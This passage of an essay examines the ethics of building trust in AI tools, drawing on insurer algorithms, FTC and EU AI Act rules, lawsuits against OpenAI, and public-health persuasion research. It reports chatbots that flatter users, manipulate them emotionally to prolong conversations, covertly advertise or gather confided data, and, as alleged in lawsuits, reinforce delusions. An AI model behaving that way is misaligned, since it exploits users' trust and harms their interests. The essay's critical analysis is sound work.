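The incentive exists whatever the court decides. An insurer pays for extra days when a prediction is too long, so it has a financial reason to find and correct such errors. When a prediction is too short, the patient bears much of the cost, unless she appeals successfully or becomes ill enough to return to hospital. A deployer's claim that it bears the cost of errors is therefore reassuring only if that is true of errors in both directions.

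The case also shows that a deployer may not need its staff's trust. Employees who believe they will lose their jobs for departing from a prediction will follow it even if they think it is wrong. Even a perfect display of the tool's uncertainty would not help a patient whose case manager was afraid to act on that uncertainty.

### Chatbots that seem to be on the user's side

A chatbot company can't discipline its users, so it depends more on their trust. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes a condition in which people trust an AI that appears supportive but pursues goals that conflict with their own. The possible harms it lists include covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance.

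Not all of these harms depend on users following advice. A covert advertisement works only if the user acts on the recommendation, but surveillance requires only that she confide in the chatbot. If she tells it about her debts and then ignores everything it suggests, she has still given the company valuable information. Measuring how often users follow advice would miss this harm. Erickson's paper develops a concept and reviews possible remedies, so it doesn't establish how often companies exploit their users in these ways.

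The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, published a similar warning in 2023. In a post titled *The Luring Test*, FTC lawyer Atleson wrote that many companies are interested in generative AI because it taps into "unearned human trust". He wrote that people may trust a machine because they assume it is impartial, and because they respond to human touches such as personal pronouns and emojis. Later experiments have given only mixed support to the second reason.

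Atleson worried that companies would use this trust, deliberately or not, to steer people into harmful decisions about money, health, education, housing or jobs. He added that users should know when a chatbot is directing them to a product or website because of a commercial relationship. That rule would cover paid recommendations, but not a company's use of a chatbot's manner to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) studies the moment when a user tries to leave a conversation with a companion chatbot. If the company earns more when the user stays, an emotional reply to a goodbye can benefit the company even without an advertiser.

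Several American states allege that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has abused its users' trust. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits; Florida had sued in June. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also allege that OpenAI falsely described ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable", and that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide.

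The eight states suing OpenAI also argue that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave harmful advice (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They cite its flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company wanted to increase engagement and make users dependent.

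OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and break reminders. It said that no system can be perfect and that it will keep adding safeguards with experts' help. It also wants states to adopt rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. On the charge of dependence, Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports the company's statement that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. That figure suggests that heavy use is not typical, but a minority of teenagers could still be heavy users. If 95 teenagers in 100 used the chatbot for 10 minutes a day and the other 5 for an hour and a half, the average would be 14 minutes.

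The claim about false statements is probably easier to prove than the claim about ChatGPT's agreeable manner. A court can compare what OpenAI told parents with what its staff knew. In a similar case in New Mexico, a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children. The states would need evidence of motive to show that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable in order to exploit people, since many users simply prefer a pleasant assistant. California brought its own suit in November, also accusing the company of deceptive safety claims, as reported in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

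### Public trust as a route to adoption

Governments also want people to trust AI, usually because they expect wider use to bring economic and social benefits. In a 2020 white paper, the European Commission named lack of trust as a main factor holding back the use of AI. A 2019 American executive order made fostering public trust and confidence in AI a principle, so that the country could realise the technology's full potential. Everett and colleagues observe that many computer scientists also try to build AI that people will trust and therefore adopt.

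These programmes usually call for better systems as well as more trust. The European guidelines call trustworthiness a prerequisite for people to develop and use AI, which suggests that a government should fix a system's faults before promoting it. A government also has less reason than a vendor to want people to follow bad advice, because it hopes for healthier citizens and a more productive economy rather than a fee for each answer.

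Officials may judge success by adoption because it is much easier to count than good decisions. A health ministry that set a target for the share of hospitals using AI could meet it as easily with the worse tool in the table as with the better one. If the ministry blamed every hospital's reluctance on a lack of trust, it might also overlook hospitals that had tested a tool and found that it performed badly on their patients.

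In his 2019 article, Metzinger dismissed the idea of trustworthy AI as nonsense and called it a "marketing narrative invented by industry". He had helped the Commission's expert group draft a list of uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and he complained that the group softened the list in the final guidelines. He argued that the word "trustworthy" reassured future customers even though the guidelines ruled out very little.

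A label can work as advertising and still be useful, as long as bad products can't get it. The 2020 white paper proposed a voluntary label for lower-risk AI. Companies that met certain requirements could use it to show customers that their products were trustworthy, and the Commission hoped this would increase the use of AI. A company with a good product could fairly advertise the label, provided that someone withdrew it from companies that stopped meeting the requirements.

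The Department of Justice alleged that Practice Fusion obtained its software's government-backed certificate by hiding from the certifying body that several versions could not export patients' data as the rules required. After certification, the company allegedly disabled the feature altogether. Doctors could receive government payments for using certified software, so the certificate also helped sell the product. Such payments give vendors more reason to obtain certificates by deception, so the certifier has to test the product rather than accept the vendor's description.

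Companies can also suggest that they are trustworthy without having a certificate. The states suing OpenAI say that it used its largely abandoned non-profit status and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research to create a façade of safety. A pledge like this is good evidence about a company's motives only if the company would lose a lot by breaking it. If the company can drop the pledge once users rely on its product, it has gained their trust while giving up very little.

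### What the law restricts

American consumer law doesn't forbid companies from raising users' trust. The FTC considers a practice unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A reassuring design might pass this test if the tool is usually right when it disagrees with users, because the benefits could exceed the harms, but it would be much harder to defend if the tool is usually wrong. A false claim of accuracy can be illegal as deception even if the product does more good than harm.

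Atleson's post explained how the FTC might apply the law but created no new rules. The agency's priorities have also changed since 2023. It has removed several posts about AI from that period, including "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm", as Common Dreams reported in *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*. The statute remains in force, and the state lawsuits rest on the states' own consumer protection laws.

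Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act deals with manipulation more directly. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or with that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads someone to a decision she would not otherwise have made and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The harm can fall on another person, so a technique that misled a doctor could break the rule by injuring her patient. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

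Many trust cues would fall outside the ban. A slightly friendlier voice might count as manipulation under some philosophical theories, but it probably wouldn't impair a doctor's ability to decide or cause significant harm. The Act's preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The ban would be much more likely to cover an AI that secretly promoted opioids for a drug company.

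Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and hiring tools. Their makers must design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much (known in the Act as automation bias), and disregard or override their output. Article 14 has no matching duty to warn people about relying on a system too little. A vendor could therefore comply by reminding doctors that its software makes mistakes, even if the doctors' real problem was ignoring its correct findings.

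The Act originally set a start date of August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, makers of mammography software do not have to comply with Article 14 by the end of 2026.

Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26 will require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer could hardly claim to have given a recruiter that authority if it punished her whenever she departed from the software's ranking.

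## What the ethics of public-health persuasion implies for AI tools

Health authorities also try to change people's minds about products, usually without selling them. Parents who refuse the measles vaccine reject something that strong evidence supports, and other people's children may catch the disease as a result. Similarly, when a radiologist dismisses an accurate tool's marks, her patients bear the consequences. Vaccination campaigns often use slogans and emotional appeals as well as facts, so perhaps a hospital could promote diagnostic software in the same way. However, the original arguments are about vaccines, screening and smoking, so any conclusion about AI is an inference from them.

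### Five conditions for overriding other values

Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, list several things that matter morally in public health, including preventing harm, fairness, respect for people's choices, privacy, honesty and trust. They think none of these is absolute. When a policy promotes health at the expense of another value, they propose five conditions for justifying it:

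1. Effectiveness: the policy will probably protect public health.
2. Proportionality: its probable benefits outweigh the values it infringes and its other bad effects.
3. Necessity: no less troubling policy would achieve the same goal.
4. Least infringement: the policy infringes other values as little as possible.
5. Public justification: whenever possible, those responsible explain and defend the infringement to the people it affects.

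For example, if paying tuberculosis patients would get them to finish their treatment, a health department should not lock them up. Someone who favours detention has to give good reasons for thinking it necessary, but doesn't always have to try the alternatives first and show that they fail. Some of the article's authors found the word "necessity" too strong. *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* (2017) argues that the third and fourth conditions are logically equivalent.

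A policy has to meet these conditions only if it infringes some other value. A hospital can publish an AI tool's local accuracy record, including its failures, without special justification, because doing so doesn't mislead or pressure anyone. It would need special justification to print "expert-level AI" beside every mark, because that label is meant to change doctors' decisions without giving them evidence.

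New evidence can change whether a policy meets the conditions. Early in the AIDS epidemic, some people called for mandatory HIV tests for pregnant women, especially in communities considered high-risk. Childress and colleagues say these proposals met none of the five conditions. After researchers found that the drug zidovudine could prevent mothers from passing the virus to their babies, the argument for some kind of screening became much stronger. Similarly, a hospital can't justify a campaign for a new tool by saying that it will probably turn out to be accurate.

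### Persuading and informing

Most ethicists who have written about health campaigns accept some persuasion. Rossi and Yudell (2012), in *The use of persuasion in public health communication*, conclude that it is sometimes a problem but not intrinsically wrong. Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022), in *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, say persuasion is easier to justify when the evidence is more certain, the risk is greater and the behaviour affects other people more. They add that health authorities should be confident that most well-informed people would agree with their reasons for persuading.

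By these standards, a campaign for the measles vaccine is easy to defend. The vaccine's benefits clearly outweigh its harms, so an honest leaflet and a persuasive one will have much the same content. A campaign for breast screening is harder to defend, because for some women it isn't clear that the benefits outweigh the harms. A leaflet meant to fill appointments would therefore differ substantially from one meant to help a woman decide.

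Supporters of persuasion can point out that many people don't want to study the evidence. Oxman and colleagues acknowledge that most people want clear instructions, and that these are enough for some. Detailed information may also widen inequalities if some groups are less able to obtain, understand or act on it. A night-shift nurse facing an urgent alert might likewise prefer "check this patient now" to a table of error rates.

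In *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?*, Wilkinson offers a bolder defence. He describes a Californian advertisement in which glamorous men's cigarettes wilt as a beautiful woman approaches, suggesting impotence. The advertisement arguably manipulates smokers, but tobacco companies had spent years portraying smoking as manly and sexy. Smokers may start to think for themselves if the two messages cancel out. If the health message has the stronger effect, they are no less manipulated than before, but they are healthier. Wilkinson accepts this second result only if the campaign's methods are no worse than the industry's, and he admits that it may still fail to respect people.

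Wilkinson's argument gives little support to raising trust in AI, because most doctors who ignore a good tool haven't fallen for anti-AI advertising. It gives more support to lowering trust. If a company has made its chatbot flattering so that people will believe it, a health authority could cite Wilkinson's argument to defend an alarming advertisement about chatbots and medicines.

Brown (2024), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, argues for informing people. She says persuasion usually means selecting reasons that favour one conclusion, which distorts the overall evidence. She particularly objects to messages that look like balanced information but aim to change behaviour. A leaflet might report that a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. The first figure is relative to the patient's existing risk and the second is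 absolute, so the benefit looks larger compared with the harm than it is.

A vendor could do the same with screening software. Suppose that for every 1,000 women screened, radiologists find 5 cancers and raise 30 false alarms without the software, and 6 cancers and 40 false alarms with it. The vendor could truthfully say that the software finds 20% more cancers and increases the false alarm rate by only one percentage point. In the same units, that is one more cancer found and ten more false alarms per 1,000 women.

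Brown is less troubled by campaigns that openly try to persuade, such as those that shame drunk drivers, because nobody mistakes them for neutral advice. We also expect a used-car salesman to leave out a car's faults. But a doctor doesn't expect her diagnostic software to try to persuade her. If she reads a confidence score or an explanation as information, but the designer chose it because it makes doctors agree with the tool, it is sneaky in Brown's sense. Brown borrows an example from McKenna in which a doctor tells a patient at length about the virtues of assistive devices and says little about their downsides, which implies that there are none worth mentioning.

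Brown thinks persuasion could be justified when large harms to third parties are at stake, but probably not when the message concerns the recipient's own health. By that standard, a hospital has a better case for persuading its doctors to trust an AI tool than a chatbot company has for persuading someone with a suspicious mole, because the doctors' decisions affect their patients.

Oxman and colleagues add that hiding uncertainty makes it harder to do the research that would resolve it. They give the example of trials on whether closing schools slows an epidemic, which are difficult to run if officials won't admit they don't know. A hospital that has told its doctors that an AI tool saves lives may have similar trouble persuading them to join a trial in which half of them work without it.

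### Experiments on vaccine messages

Persuasion and openness can both affect trust. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, reported in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. Some participants read specific favourable or unfavourable facts about a hypothetical vaccine, such as that it was less effective than a flu vaccine. Others read vague reassurance, such as that its side effects were "acceptable".

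Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* quotes Petersen as saying that hesitancy caused by openness is "reason-based", so officials can still discuss those reasons with people. People who learn that a vaccine is less effective also have a reason to want it less, so the drop in willingness isn't necessarily a failure of communication.

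*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared realistic persuasive messages with balanced ones. In April 2021, 1,959 unvaccinated British adults under 50 read one of two texts about COVID-19 vaccines. One, adapted from the National Health Service website, encouraged vaccination and called the vaccines "safe and effective". The other presented vaccination as a personal choice and gave trial results, the frequency of side effects and the remaining uncertainties. In a second experiment, 1,034 people read a persuasive or a balanced text about building a nuclear power station.

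| Topic and text | Trust in the information (1–7) | Trust in its producers (1–7) | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, persuasive | 5.28 | 5.16 | No significant difference in intention to get vaccinated |
| Vaccine, balanced | 5.39 | 5.28 | |
| Nuclear power, persuasive | 4.70 | 4.35 | More support for the power station |
| Nuclear power, balanced | 4.92 | 4.63 | Less support |

The differences in trust were significant only for nuclear power. In both experiments, people who already doubted the vaccines or nuclear power trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one. If doctors react similarly, a hospital that wants to reach doctors who distrust its software should be especially careful to mention the software's faults.

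The nuclear experiment also shows why a company shouldn't judge a message only by its effect on behaviour. The persuasive text won more support for the power station, although readers found it less trustworthy. A designer who measured only how often users accepted a tool's advice could likewise choose a persuasive message and not notice the loss of trust.

In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns tested what happens when a reassuring estimate turns out to be too optimistic. In December 2020, 2,165 British adults read an estimate of a hypothetical vaccine's effectiveness or safety. Some saw a single figure and others also saw a range. Seeing the range did not make people less willing to take the vaccine. Later in the survey, the researchers told participants that the true result was at the bad end of the range. After the bad news about effectiveness,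 those who had seen the range were more willing to take the vaccine than those who had seen only the single figure. The result for safety was similar but not quite statistically significant. The participants were unusually keen on vaccination, so a more hesitant group might have reacted worse to the range.

This finding may be useful to designers, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandon a forecasting model after watching it make mistakes. Users who read in advance that a tool would be wrong in 25% to 35% of disagreements might be less shocked by its mistakes.

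Other studies have found that admitting uncertainty can reduce trust. Ratcliff (2024), in *Framing COVID-19 Vaccine Preprint Research as Uncertain*, reports that people who read a hedged news article about vaccine research had less favourable attitudes and intentions, and found the scientists less trustworthy. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, found that people trusted a claim about eye protection less, and were less inclined to wear it, when they read that the evidence was of low quality. People should respond to weak evidence this way, but it means an honest communicator can't count on being believed.

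How people are told about uncertainty may explain some of the disagreement. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite research in which verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust but numerical ranges did not. If this is true of software, "AI can make mistakes" is a poor warning. "Right in 210 of 300 disagreements at this hospital, so probably between 65% and 75% of the time" would tell doctors more and might reduce their trust less.

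But greater trust may not increase uptake. In *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, researchers showed unvaccinated adults in Germany real statements by scientists about the pandemic that had turned out mostly right or mostly wrong. In a pretest, the wrong statements had left people with less trust in science than the right ones, but the researchers found no evidence that trust changed what people intended to do. *Infographics on risks associated with COVID-19* reports that a balanced graphic about the AstraZeneca vaccine made Germans think the vaccine was less risky but did not make them more willing to get it. A hospital that chooses openness should therefore do so because it is honest and helps doctors judge the tool, without expecting it to increase use.

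Secrecy can also do lasting harm. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 265 of 763 vaccine-hesitant people said communication from scientists and politicians about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of the 265 felt important information was missing. People aren't always right about why they distrust something, but a hospital that oversold one AI tool could plausibly make its doctors suspicious of the next.

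### How AI tools differ from vaccines

A vaccination campaign can reasonably aim for more people to say yes, because a vaccine protects a reluctant person as well as an enthusiastic one, and no one can accept only the doses that will help her. A radiologist, however, decides thousands of times whether to accept an AI's advice, and she should sometimes say no. The number of the software's marks that radiologists accept is therefore a bad measure of a campaign for mammography software, even though the number of people vaccinated is a fair measure of a vaccination campaign's success.

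A vaccine trial compares people who receive the vaccine with people who don't, so it measures the benefit of taking it, whereas a test of an AI's accuracy measures how often the software is right by itself. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. A hospital would need evidence that doctors make better decisions with a tool before promoting it as health authorities promote vaccines.

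Regulators approve vaccines before health authorities promote them. They also regulate medical devices, including some AI software, but a general chatbot can answer questions on thousands of subjects, and no regulator has checked its answers. Even approval doesn't cover everything people say about a product. Oxman and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration made the producers of the flu drugs Relenza and Tamiflu state on the label that nobody had proved the drugs reduced complications. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could still claim that the drugs reduced complications and saved lives.

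A health authority has less reason to exaggerate than an AI vendor because it has no product to sell. But Oxman and colleagues note that European rules against misleading advertising apply to companies and not to health authorities, so a vendor can't excuse an exaggerated claim about its software by saying that governments exaggerate too.

Vaccination and AI advice can both benefit third parties, but someone who accepts a vaccine bears the risk of side effects herself. When a doctor accepts an AI's advice, her patient gets most of the benefit and bears most of the harm. Oxman and colleagues say that the people affected by a persuasive message should help decide whether and how to use it. For diagnostic software, this would mean consulting patients as well as doctors, since patients may disagree with the hospital about how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional cancer found.

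A vaccine can become less effective as a virus evolves, but an AI tool can change more easily because its vendor can replace the model overnight. The hospital would therefore have to justify its campaign again after every major update, just as new evidence about zidovudine reopened the debate about HIV screening.

Openness is more practical when decisions are repeated. During an epidemic, health authorities may have to act before they know which message works. A hospital whose doctors use a tool every day can usually try an informative display for a few months, measure the results and change it. Vaccination has a different advantage. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* notes that it is a medical procedure and in some countries requires informed consent. The appointment gives someone an occasion to explain the risks, which chatbot users don't have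 before each answer.

### A hospital's campaign for a diagnostic tool

Suppose a hospital has tested a diagnostic tool on its own patients. In a year, the tool and the doctors disagree about 300 yes-or-no diagnoses, and the tool is right about 210 of them. In these disagreements, doctors follow 40% of the tool's right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. The hospital is considering adding the slogan "Trust the AI: it saves lives" to every screen, which would raise both figures to 60%. It could instead display the tool's record for each type of case, which might help doctors follow more of the right advice without following more of the wrong advice.

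| What the hospital does | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84 | 36 | 138 |
| Displays the slogan | 126 | 54 | 162 |
| Displays the record by type of case | 126 | 36 | 180 |

The slogan meets the effectiveness condition because it leads doctors to make 24 more correct decisions. It may also meet the proportionality condition, unless following 18 more pieces of wrong advice does more harm than following 42 more pieces of right advice prevents. But it doesn't meet the necessity condition if the record works better.

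The record might work less well. If doctors who saw it followed the tool's advice only 100 times when it was right and 36 times when it was wrong, they would make 154 correct decisions, 8 fewer than with the slogan. The hospital would still have to consider other honest methods, such as requiring a second look at the types of case the tool usually gets right. If it had good reason to think that none of them would work as well as the slogan, it could claim that the slogan was necessary.

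To meet the condition of least infringement, the hospital would then have to choose the mildest message that worked. For example, the head of department could ask her colleagues to take the tool's advice more seriously and tell them that it was right in 210 of 300 cases. This would be open persuasion, and doctors could argue with her. The slogan is worse because it leaves out the 90 cases in which the tool was wrong, and because a test of diagnoses can't establish that the tool "saves lives".

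Public justification would require the hospital to explain its campaign to the doctors and, if possible, to patients. The hospital should also disclose any discount or research funding it receives from the vendor. Childress and colleagues expect even private groups that work on public health to be open about conflicts of interest.

### A vendor's campaign for a general chatbot

A company that promotes its chatbot as an expert on everything would have trouble meeting even the effectiveness condition. Researchers can measure whether a vaccine works because it prevents a particular disease, but "better answers" is too broad a goal to test. A chatbot that is reliable about grammar may also be unreliable about drug interactions.

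An average could also hide a failure of proportionality. Suppose users disagree with the chatbot about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The chatbot is right about 720 of the 900 everyday questions but only 40 of the 100 questions about medicines. If a campaign makes users follow the chatbot's advice 10 percentage points more often on both kinds of question, they will make 54 more correct decisions on everyday questions and 2 fewer on medicines. The company could truthfully report 52 more correct decisions overall. But if a mistake about medicines is 30 times as harmful as an everyday one, the campaign will have done more harm than good.

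The company could limit the harm by showing the chatbot's accuracy on each subject or having it decline questions that it often gets wrong. With these options available, a general appeal for trust isn't necessary. The company also profits from greater use, so users have reason to doubt its judgement that such an appeal is proportionate.

Most chatbot users are also deciding for themselves. Childress and colleagues think that overriding someone's informed choice for her own good is very hard to justify. They warn that public health officials sometimes avoid this objection by stretching the idea of harm to others, for instance to include the cost to society of a motorcyclist's injuries. A chatbot company could similarly justify raising trust by saying that everyone gains from a more productive economy. Childress and colleagues suggest guarding against such rationalisations by requiring consistency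 across cases, especially when motives are mixed. If the company thinks the economic benefit justifies raising trust where its chatbot is reliable, it should be equally willing to lower trust where the chatbot is unreliable, even though that would reduce use.

A narrower campaign would be easier to defend. The company could promote the chatbot for a single use, such as explaining hospital letters in plain language, after an independent group had tested it with patients. The advertisement could list the results and who paid for the test. If the company later replaced the model, it would have to withdraw the advertisement until someone had repeated the test.
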